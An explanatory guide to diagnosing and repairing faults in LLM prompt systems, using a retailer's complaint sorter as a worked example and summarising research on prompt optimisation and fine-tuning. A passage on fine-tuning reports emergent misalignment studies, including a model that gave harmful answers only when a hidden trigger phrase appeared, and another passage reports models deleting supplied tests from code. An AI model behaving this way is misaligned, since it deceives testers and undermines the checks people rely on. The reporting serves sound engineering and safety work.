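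Next, staff read the complete text the model received, noting anything the software added or cut off. Liang and colleagues found that faults in prompt-based software can come from outside the prompt, which they say the research literature seldom acknowledges. The log should also show which model answered. According to InfoQ, Claude Code passes tasks to a cheaper model more often than users expect, and this is visible only in its detailed logs.

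If a reference answer is wrong, staff correct it and score both prompts again. If the old prompt now fails too, something has probably changed at the provider or elsewhere in the system. In this example only the new prompt fails, so the edit is the most likely cause.

### Rank the fault

The retailer receives about 400 complaints a day, 40 of them in Spanish. If the edit makes 30% of the Spanish labels wrong, it causes 12 extra errors a day. That rate comes from six failures in 20 cases, so the actual number could plausibly be anywhere from about five to 22 extra errors a day.

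The urgency of a fix depends on how serious and reversible the harm is, as well as how many people it affects. A customer who wrongly gets a repair can still receive a refund later, so most of these errors are reversible. A missed battery fire may cause irreversible harm and deserves an immediate response, even if it happens once a month. A slightly colder tone in every reply affects far more people but can wait for the next planned release. The Spanish fault falls between these, and the retailer decides to act the same day because the fault burdens one group of customers.

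*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* recommends ranking users' reports by frequency and business impact. These criteria leave out reversibility, so a rare fault with permanent consequences could rank too low. No experiment shows which ranking method works best.

### Contain the harm

Containing a fault limits the damage while staff look for the cause. If the fault could injure someone, staff should contain it before confirming that it is real, because a false alarm does less harm than a delay.

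| Measure | When it fits | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back to the last good configuration | A recent change caused the fault, and the old configuration still works | Customers lose the benefits of the change, and the old prompt may not suit newer tools or documents |
| Patch the prompt | The fault is narrow, and a rollback is impossible or would do more harm | A hurried patch can cause new faults |
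| Switch to a pinned version | The provider has moved an alias to another model | The pinned model may differ from the one the retailer tested, and the provider will eventually retire it |
| Send affected cases to a person | Software can recognise these cases, and staff have time for them | Queues grow, and busy staff may simply accept the model's suggestion |
| Turn the feature off | The harm is serious, and nobody can tell which cases the fault affects | All customers lose the service, and manual work may be slow |

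The retailer rolls back the whole edit, even though it had improved the English labels. The old prompt mislabels about 20 more English complaints each day but 12 fewer Spanish ones. Using the old prompt for Spanish alone would avoid the extra English errors, but it relies on language detection that the retailer has never tested in the live system. A full rollback restores a service whose faults staff already know. If the repair were likely to take months, the untested option would be worth the trouble.

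Staff then have to check that the rollback worked by comparing the text the live model receives with the stored old prompt and rerunning the six complaints. The same comparison would test the claim that Claude Code's prompt still contained Anthropic's length limit after Anthropic withdrew the limit.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* recommends first helping a failed agent to recover, for example by asking it to reflect and retry, or by restarting from the faulty step with corrected information. This seems to contradict the advice to roll back early, but it makes sense for a single task that has visibly gone wrong. A wrong complaint label gives no sign of being wrong, so nothing would prompt a retry, and the same instructions would keep causing other complaints to be mislabelled.

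The EU's AI Act makes containment a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 20*, a company that has put such a system on the market and has reason to believe it breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system poses a risk as the Act defines it, the company must also immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the starting date for these rules as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

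The Act also protects evidence. After a serious incident, the company must tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause (the text appears in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*). This rule restricts investigations, not every emergency measure, but a careless rollback could destroy the same evidence. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that a company may submit an incomplete first report, so it doesn't have to understand the fault before telling the authorities.

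Such a case can begin with an ordinary drop in accuracy. The Commission's draft guidance lists misclassifications and significant losses of accuracy as possible incidents or malfunctions, according to another law firm, Hunton. The complaint sorter is probably not a high-risk system, but the retailer should still save the faulty prompt, the settings and the logs before it rolls back, because it needs them to find the cause.

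### Find the cause

Staff begin by listing every difference between the last good configuration and the faulty one. This is easy only if someone has kept earlier versions. The developers Liang and colleagues studied also wanted to know the reason for each change. Dingler recommends giving every prompt an owner and a change history, and storing prompts in the same version-control system as program code.

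Here the model, settings and documents are the same, and only two lines differ. The retailer restores them one at a time and runs each version on the 20 Spanish complaints:

| Version | Correct Spanish labels |
|---|---|
| Old prompt | 17 |
| Old prompt with the English key phrases | 11 |
| Old prompt with the request for shorter replies | 17 |
| Old prompt with both lines | 11 |

The key phrases account for the whole loss. To see whether the lines also affect each other, staff calculate:

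interaction = both lines − first line only − second line only + old prompt

The result is 11 − 11 − 17 + 17 = 0. A clearly negative result would mean the lines do more harm together than their separate effects predict. For example, one line might tell the sorter to quote the returns rule in every reply, and another might limit replies to 80 words. Each could work well alone, but together they might leave no room in the reply for the repair time.

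Earlier research makes the diagnosis plausible. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) examined how the parts of system prompts relate to performance in several languages, and found that instructions about switching between languages were associated with lower accuracy and consistency and often distorted the meaning. Those instructions differ from a list of key phrases, so the retailer still needed its own test.

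When a prompt has grown over many months, there may be no single edit to undo. Ablation starts from the full prompt and removes one part at a time. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives an example with a problem about workers assembling a puzzle, to which the model normally answered 1. The researchers removed each of three parts in turn and collected five answers:

- Without the instruction to convert the units, all five answers changed, four of them to 60.
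- Without the instruction to report a smaller number than the calculated one, no answer changed.
- Without the size of the puzzle and the workers' speed, one answer changed.

The last result is misleading because nobody can solve the problem without those figures. The model guessed small numbers, and most of the guesses happened to match its earlier answer. Ablation on a single case can make an essential part look unimportant, so staff should use many cases and check whether the answers are correct, as well as whether they changed.

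Testing a part by removing it can also lead to a different conclusion from testing it by adding it. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five components of an agent. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on questions that require several documents, tool use alone averaged 0.233 over ten repetitions. Adding structured reasoning lowered the score to 0.215, and adding self-checking instead lowered it to 0.193. If the two losses added up, the score with both additions would be 0.175, but it was 0.220. Each addition therefore seems harmful when added to tool use alone, but helpful when removed from the set of three. Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) found a similar pattern in a very small model, where two parts of a prompt lowered accuracy when added, yet removing any part from the finished prompt also lowered it.

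Testing single lines is still useful despite such interactions. In Liu's main experiment, the sum of the five separate effects explained about 92% of the variation in scores, and including effects for pairs made predictions worse. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the combinations scored almost the same. Testing single lines first is therefore reasonable, followed by combinations if no single line explains the failure. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten lines have 1,024 possible combinations.

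Delta debugging searches a long list of changes more efficiently. Its inventors, Zeller and Hildebrandt, designed it for ordinary programs, and *DDOR* (2026) now uses it to find which words make a model refuse a harmless request. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses it to remove unnecessary examples from prompts. For a faulty edit, it works roughly as follows:

1. Divide the changed lines into two halves and add each half separately to the old prompt.
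2. If one half causes the failure, discard the other half and divide again.
3. If neither half does, the cause involves lines from both. Divide the lines into smaller groups, and test each group alone and then the full edit without that group. Keep any smaller set that still fails.
4. Stop when removing any remaining line makes the failure disappear.

If exactly one of 16 changed lines caused the failure, the search takes four rounds and at most eight tests. But the method assumes that each test's result is reliable. If each test has a 5% chance of giving the wrong result, the chance of at least one wrong result in eight tests is 34%, so every test should consist of repeated runs on several cases.

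An agent's wrong decision at step 7 may not cause a visible failure until step 50, and even the best models are poor at identifying the faulty step, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*. A model's diagnosis is therefore only a hypothesis that needs testing. *DoVer* (2025) tests such diagnoses by changing the suspected step, replaying the task from there and checking whether the outcome improves.

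Sometimes no prompt change helps because the model lacks the necessary skill. Shbita and colleagues tested a small IBM model on writing database queries in GraphQL. It got about 20% right, and better prompts raised this only to 27%. To diagnose the problem, they trained a copy on the test questions themselves, and it reached 96%. They concluded that the model had seen too few examples. Their better evidence for this is that training on 10,000 separate examples gave 50%, or 60% when mixed with about a million general ones, because the 96% shows only that the model could learn those particular answers.

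### Repair and verify

Deleting the key phrases is the simplest repair, but it would also undo much of the improvement in English. The retailer instead replaces them with a short description of what each label means in any language. Before adding text, staff should look for lines they can remove or that contradict each other. *Arbiter* (2026) cites an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues in which instruction files written by a language model made coding agents less successful and more expensive to run.

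The retailer then runs four checks:

1. **The failed cases.** All six complaints get the right label in five runs out of five. This is the weakest check, because whoever wrote the repair had read these complaints.
2. **Fresh cases of the same kind.** Two Spanish-speaking members of staff label 200 new complaints from October. The old prompt gets 171 right, the faulty one 118 and the repaired one 176. Running the faulty prompt again shows that the new complaints are capable of exposing the fault.
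3. **The full reference set.** The repaired prompt labels 164 of the 180 English complaints and 17 of the 20 Spanish ones correctly, a total of 181. The code checks find the repair time in every reply that needs it.
4. **The bias tests.** In the name-swap test, refunds are 0.5 percentage points more common under English names, plus or minus 1.9. The retailer had set a limit of three points.

On the fresh complaints, the repaired prompt fixes 13 of the old prompt's errors and introduces eight new ones. The net gain is 2.5 points, plus or minus 4.5, so the true result could be a loss of two points. The retailer had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to five points, so the repair passes.

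### Release in stages

A staged release gives the new configuration to some customers first, so that a fault the tests missed does less damage. Dingler recommends it for prompts, and Anthropic adopted it for risky changes after the faults in Claude Code. Neither offers evidence on how large the stages should be or how long they should last.

The retailer can decide what share of complaints to give the repaired prompt by looking at the smallest group it needs to watch. With 5% of all complaints, only two a day would be in Spanish. It chooses half of all complaints for one week, which includes about 140 in Spanish, and staff check the label on each of those. At the old error rate of 15%, about 21 labels would be wrong, and there would be only about a 2% chance of more than 30 errors. The retailer therefore decides beforehand to roll back if there are more than 30. It also watches how many customers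 write again about the same problem. At the end of the week, 18 labels are wrong and repeat complaints have not risen, so the retailer uses the repaired prompt for everyone.

The retailer also moves 60 of the new Spanish complaints into the reference set, bringing its Spanish total to 80, and adds a separate limit for Spanish to its release gate. It keeps the other 140 held out for later checks.

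### Correct past decisions and keep a record

Fixing the prompt doesn't help customers who already received a wrong answer, so staff reread all 120 Spanish complaints from the days when the faulty prompt was live, including those from customers who never objected. They find 52 wrong labels and offer refunds to 19 people. For the 1,080 English complaints, they rerun the old prompt and read only the cases, probably a little over 100, where its label differs from the one the customer got.

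Companies sometimes compensate customers for such errors. Popchanovska and colleagues note that Air Canada had to compensate a passenger after its chatbot invented a refund policy. After the Claude Code faults, Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers, which meant it didn't have to work out how much each one had lost.

Throughout the process, one person keeps a record that would let a colleague repeat the tests and understand each decision. The European Commission has published a draft template for reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems, and companies that may need to file such reports can use it as a model. A shorter record is enough for the complaint sorter:

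| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fault | Six of 20 Spanish test complaints went from right to wrong |
| Person responsible | Elena Moreno, support operations |
| Versions | Prompt 12 (old), prompt 13 (two-line edit), prompt 14 (repair) |
| Settings | Same pinned model, temperature of 0.2 and returns policy of 1 September for all three prompts |
| Time live | 2 November, 09:00, to 5 November, 11:40 |
| Confirmation | 5 November: prompt 12 right in 29 of 30 runs, prompt 13 in 2 of 30; second reader agreed with the reference labels |
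| Priority | Same day: about 12 extra errors a day, mostly reversible, all in one language group |
| Containment | 5 November, 11:40: rollback to prompt 12; live text matched the stored copy |
| Cause | 6 November: English key phrases; no interaction with the request for shorter replies |
| Repair | 9 November: description of each label in place of the key phrases |
| Verification | 13 November: 176 of 200 new Spanish complaints right (prompt 12: 171); 181 of 200 on the reference set; name gap 0.5 points, plus or minus 1.9 |
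| Release decision | 16 November: half of all complaints; 23 November: all complaints, after 18 errors in 140 Spanish labels |
| Past decisions | 120 Spanish labels reread, 52 wrong, 19 refunds offered; English review due 27 November |
| Prevention | 60 new Spanish cases in the reference set; separate Spanish limit in the release gate |

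## Which repairs last, and what do they break?

The retailer's repair replaced one faulty line and passed every check in November. It could still stop working when the provider retires the model, and the sorter still mislabels about one complaint in ten. Several other repairs are available, and each has its own side effects:

| Repair | What it can fix | Possible side effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
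| Automatic prompt rewriting | Missing or unclear rules | Breaks cases that used to work | Controlled experiments, mostly with small test sets |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Unfamiliar labels and formats | Pulls answers towards the examples | Large effects in both directions |
| Fixed output format | Output that other software cannot read | Lowers accuracy in some models | Tests of many models, with some conflicts |
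| Majority voting | Occasional errors | Makes frequent errors more frequent | A proof and several experiments |
| Fine-tuning | A skill the model lacks | Damages behaviour on other tasks | Clear results for bad training data, less for ordinary data |
| Another model | Broad weaknesses | Changes habits the deployer relied on | Few direct studies |

### How an automatic optimiser works

An automatic prompt optimiser uses one language model to rewrite the instructions of another, called the solver. Most versions repeat four steps:

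1. The solver answers a set of working cases with the current prompt, and a program marks the answers.
2. The optimiser reads the prompt and the failures, and often the successes too, then writes a new prompt.
3. The solver answers a second set, the validation cases, with the new prompt.
4. A selection rule keeps or discards the new prompt, usually according to its validation score.

The winning score tends to be too high because picking the highest score favours prompts that did well by chance. Suppose ten edits have no real effect, and the measured change for each has a standard error of 2.4 points, as it did for the retailer's edit. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will seem to gain 3.7 points on average. Testing the winning prompt on held-out cases can show that the gain isn't real.

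*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) measured both what prompt rewrites fixed and what they broke. GPT-5 rewrote prompts for two solvers, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, in up to three rounds. The five benchmarks covered courtroom hearsay, exam questions in six subjects (MMLU), instructions with checkable constraints (IFBench), competition mathematics (AIME) and the removal of private details from requests (PUPA). From the second round, GPT-5 also saw which cases its previous edit had fixed or broken, but it never saw the test cases.

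| Benchmark and solver | Validation change, points | Test change, points | Recoveries | Item regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, GPT-4.1 Mini | +6.2 | −3.3 | 3 | 4 |
| PUPA, GPT-4o-mini | +13.3 | +10.5 | 7 | 3 |
| PUPA, GPT-4.1 Mini | +23.3 | +26.3 | 10 | 0 |
| IFBench, GPT-4o-mini | +15.8 | +4.8 | 6 | 4 |
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 Mini | +14.3 | +23.8 | 12 | 2 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | +12.0 | −2.0 | 8 | 9 |
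| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | +20.0 | +2.0 | 7 | 6 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o-mini | +5.5 | +2.0 | 31 | 23 |
| MMLU, GPT-4.1 Mini | −0.7 | +2.3 | 17 | 8 |

If each exam subject is counted separately, 17 runs ended with an edited prompt. Their scores rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation cases but 5.2 on test cases, so about a third of the apparent gain did not carry over. In five of the nine configurations, the number of cases whose result changed was at least five times the net change. For hearsay with GPT-4o-mini, for example, 17 of 49 results changed, for a net loss of one.

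The test sets were small, with 30 to 66 cases for each benchmark or exam subject. McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.05 for only two of the nine rows, PUPA and IFBench with GPT-4.1 Mini. Noise probably explains little of the churn, at least on IFBench, where rerunning an unchanged prompt altered one of 42 results and running an edited prompt altered ten. Optimisation cost $0.21 to $4.80 per configuration.

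Giving the optimiser the test cases as feedback can inflate the score. In a separate run with an earlier version of the optimiser, the starting prompt classified 68.8% of 64 hearsay cases correctly. Optimisation raised this to 73.4% when the test cases stayed hidden, and to 95.3% when the optimiser received them.

In a small experiment on hearsay, telling GPT-5 what its last edit had fixed and broken made later edits less disruptive. An average of 3.1 of the 25 working cases changed in each round with this feedback, compared with 5.2 without it. But test accuracy fell by more than five points either way.

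### What a regression gate gives up

Mitra and Mahmud's program built on every edit, even harmful ones. In one hearsay run, the first rewrite lowered validation accuracy from 68% to 44%, but the third version reached 80%. A rule against harmful edits would have rejected the first rewrite. In this case, that would not have hurt the result, because the final prompt did slightly worse than the original on the test cases.

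A gate can also block a valuable change. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran three optimisers, GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the solver. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, the prompt asked for valid citations, short answers and output only in JSON, a text format that programs can read. The optimisers scored only whether the answer was correct.

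Correct answers rose from 19% to between 41% and 54%, depending on the optimiser, but the share of outputs with valid citations fell by 11 to 42 points. The new prompts led the model to write out its reasoning first, and because the researchers capped each output at 200 tokens, 14% to 47% of responses ended before giving an answer. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, the citation problem disappeared and accuracy rose to between 55% and 64%. Many responses still had reasoning before the JSON, so a strict parser would reject them.

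Han and Kim also tried a gate that rejected any prompt with more new violations than repairs on any requirement. With the 200-token cap, it rejected every optimised prompt on HotpotQA and kept the original in all nine runs, losing the whole gain in accuracy. The edits did do harm under that cap, but raising the cap would have removed the harm and kept the gain. The gate was also sensitive to noise. In three runs, the original prompt failed its own gate when the researchers tested it again.

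Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, propose a gate that allows some regressions but demands stronger evidence of a gain. With R recoveries and G item regressions, it accepts an edit only if all three conditions hold:

- R is greater than λG, where λ is at least 1 and sets how many recoveries must make up for one regression.
- A one-sided test shows that chance would rarely produce such a favourable split.
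- G is no more than a chosen share of the cases that used to pass.

With λ = 1, the test is a one-sided McNemar test. A repair with eight recoveries and no regressions passes, but one with five recoveries and three regressions does not.

The researchers compared this gate with one that accepts any edit that raises the average. They used both to edit standing instructions for agents, with four models on five benchmarks. SAGE had a lower regression rate in 19 of the 20 combinations and a higher final score in all 20, by 8.7 points on average. The regression rate counts only damage from accepted edits, so a gate can lower it by accepting fewer edits. The final scores are better evidence that caution helped. However, the researchers reused the same validation cases for many decisions, so the test does not limit the chance of a mistake across all of them.

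SAGE would have rejected the retailer's two-line edit, because 14 recoveries against 10 regressions give a one-sided p-value of 0.27. But it would also have rejected the later repair, whose 13 recoveries and 8 regressions on the fresh Spanish complaints give a p-value of 0.19. The retailer tried to rule out a serious loss. Requiring proof of a gain instead means rejecting many modest improvements unless the test set is large.

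An optimiser can also repair the cases that an edit breaks instead of rejecting the edit. In *SEPO* (2026), the optimiser targets the next edit at those cases and uses other failures to keep the repair general.

Some rules work better in ordinary code than in a prompt. In *Trace2Policy*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) refined a set of rules for auditing disputes at a logistics company. As code, the rules decided 79.6% of 993 cases correctly. As a prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, they were correct in 69.8%, less than the 74.6% the company would have achieved by approving everything. Engineers had spent 22 days improving the code, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using code. On 139 other cases, the code scored 74.1% and a model with a minimal prompt scored 82.7%. Code is better suited to exact rules, such as whether a purchase is more than 30 days old, than to judgements about what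 a customer means.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Examples can show a model what a label means or how an answer should look. They help most when the task is unfamiliar. *Do LLMs Reliably Identify Correct Information Units in Aphasic Discourse?* (2026) asked small models to pick out informative words in the speech of people with a language disorder. Examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's F1 score from 0.620 to 0.817 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 0.385 to 0.782.

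In other cases the same technique greatly reduces accuracy. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) had GPT-5.4 decide whether 154 contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. It was right on 53.9% with a standard set of examples and on 92.9% without them. With the examples, it answered "yes" almost every time.

*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) also found that the effect depends on the model. Llama 3.1 8B needed examples to learn the output format, Llama 4 Scout did best without any, and GPT-4o-mini changed little. Newer models can still benefit from examples. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), GPT-6.1-Terra with reasoning switched off improved substantially on an artificial pattern task, exceeding 80% accuracy with 32 examples. But long examples of reasoning can hurt models that already reason on their own. In *From Harm to Help*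 (2025), a single example lowered accuracy on competition mathematics by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%.

Correctly labelled examples in a prompt can still lower a model's accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 examples of sentences labelled positive or negative. They then rewrote some in an unusual form, such as "I can't say this film is wonderful", and corrected the labels to match. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell, in some cases below the level with no examples. They argue that a model infers from examples what kind of input to expect, as well as what the task is.

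Any examples the retailer adds should therefore resemble real complaints in language, length and tone. The retailer should compare the prompt with and without the examples, and remove any complaints used as examples from the reference set, because the prompt now contains their answers.

### Fixed output formats

A deployer can request a format in the prompt or have the software enforce it through constrained decoding, which blocks every next token that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest to total 100%. Suppose the sorter gives "refund" a probability of 60%, "repair" 20% and the chatty opening "Sure" 20%. If the software blocks "Sure", the other two rise to 75% and 25%. The output is always a valid label, but it can still be the wrong one.

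*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic questions, with answers in four formats. Asking for a format without enforcing it lowered the average accuracy of the six open models by one to seven points. Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, gained one to three points. Most of the loss in open models came from the request, not from enforcement. Letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer to the format in a second call raised accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two.

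Researchers disagree about whether enforcing an output format itself does harm. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that enforcement cannot lower the chance of the right answer if the prompt and the preceding reasoning stay the same and the format permits that answer. In their tests of open models, enforcement matched or beat unconstrained output when both used the same prompt and format. But in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), enforcing JSON lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points, gpt-oss-20b's by 4.4 and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points when they enforced XML, because the model often wrote a placeholder instead of doing the calculation.

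The proof covers only the final answer. If the format also restricts the reasoning, it can stop the model from working through the problem, which may explain some of the conflict. A deployer has to compare accuracy with and without enforcement on the model it uses.

A program that checks only the format would miss many errors. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models on extracting information as JSON. All of them produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right.

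### Majority voting

Running the same case several times and taking the most common answer removes occasional errors. If each run is right with probability p, independently of the others, and there are only two possible answers, the chance that at least three of five runs are right is:

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

| Right in a single run | Right after 5 votes | Right after 25 votes |
|---|---|---|
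| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 10% | 1% | under 0.1% |

Voting therefore makes the sorter more consistent on every case in the table, but it also makes the sorter wrong more often on cases it usually gets wrong. With five votes per complaint, the sorter would almost never have correctly sorted the six Spanish complaints that failed under the faulty prompt.

When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, as the number of votes grows, the result converges to the answer the model gives most often. If a complaint gets the right label in 40% of runs and each of two wrong labels in 30%, choosing the most common label from five runs raises accuracy to about 45%, with ties broken at random.

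Models often repeat the same mistake on difficult questions, so voting among several runs can fail. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) gave 198 graduate-level science questions to small models from two families, and voting backfired on 56.6% of them for one family and 65.7% for the other. Voting can also fail with larger models. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote among three Gemini runs scored 77.4, compared with 78.5 for a single call, because the runs shared misreadings.

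Turning on a model's reasoning may make agreement between runs weaker evidence that an answer is right. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to be identical when reasoning was on.

A second check that can overrule the vote brings back item regressions. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found that such checks correct some wrong answers and spoil some right ones, and that checks with similar accuracy gains can spoil different numbers of right answers. Before paying for five calls per complaint, the retailer should test on reference cases whether its errors are occasional or persistent.

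### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the answers in a set of training examples more likely. The same weights produce the model's answers to everything else. If the retailer trained only on Spanish complaints, nothing in the training would penalise the model for becoming less accurate on English ones or less likely to refuse a dangerous request. Researchers call such losses forgetting. Mixing general examples into the training data is a common precaution.

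Training a model on a narrow task can also cause unwanted behavior on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. On selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful answers 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the code alone did not cause it.

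Another version of the model learned to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. It gave harmful answers to other questions when they included the phrase, and behaved normally otherwise. A tester who did not know the phrase would have missed the fault.

Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and got harmful answers up to 40% of the time. OpenAI researchers found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples could restore normal behaviour. All these experiments used deliberately bad data, so they do not show how often an ordinary business dataset would do similar damage. But a retailer that trains a model on old customer service replies could include many in which staff misled customers. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that even harmless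 training data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

A customised model therefore needs tests beyond its own task, each compared with the original model under the same system prompt:

- cases from languages, products and request types that the training data lacked;
- a general exam, to detect forgetting;
- requests that the model should refuse, and similar harmless ones that it should answer;
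- counterfactual pairs, because training on past decisions can teach past bias;
- open questions on unrelated subjects, with and without phrases that are common in the training data.

Fine-tuning can also interfere with other repairs. In *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility*, Ueno, Kogo and colleagues (2025) used prompt tuning, a lighter method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a list of numbers to place before the prompt. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt brought an untuned IBM model's output closer to the reference texts, but moved the tuned model's output further from them. The researchers suggest that the examples no longer matched the kind of prompt used in tuning, and they advise settling the prompt before tuning.

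### Moving to another model

A repair made by fine-tuning is lost when the underlying model is replaced. A prompt can be reused with the new model, but its effect may change.

*Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (Jacopin, 2026) shows that model behavior can change abruptly between versions. The models had to write a priority queue and keep the tests supplied in the prompt. In Python, where the tests were embedded in the code's documentation, Claude Haiku 3 kept all of them, Haiku 3.5 removed all of them, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all. In Rust, where the tests came in a separate block, Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 removed all of them and Opus 4.6 kept them.

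The three older Opus models still wrote correct Rust code. A check that only ran the program would have passed them, although the programmer had lost the tests that protect later changes. The study used a single programming task, so it shows that such reversals happen but not how common they are. Deployers therefore have reason to test behavior they take for granted, such as whether the sorter leaves order numbers unchanged in its replies.

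There is less evidence on how to adapt a prompt to a new model. Ueno and colleagues expect adaptation to take as much prompt work as building a new application. The prompts they generated with a language model did not perform significantly better than prompts written by people. Their work dates from early 2025, and current optimisers may do better.

An optimised prompt may also fit one model too closely. Mitra and Mahmud gave GPT-4o-mini the mathematics prompt that GPT-5 had written for GPT-4.1 Mini, and the model solved two of 30 problems, down from five with the plain starting prompt. The difference is small enough to be noise, but the toxicity study by Ma and colleagues also found that the best prompt for older models was not the best for the newest one.

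Before moving to a new model, the retailer can test it with three prompts: the current one, a plain version without the accumulated patches and examples, and one adapted to the new model. It should choose among them using the working cases, then confirm the choice on held-out ones. If the plain version does as well as the others, the retailer can drop the patches and will have less to retest the next time it changes models.
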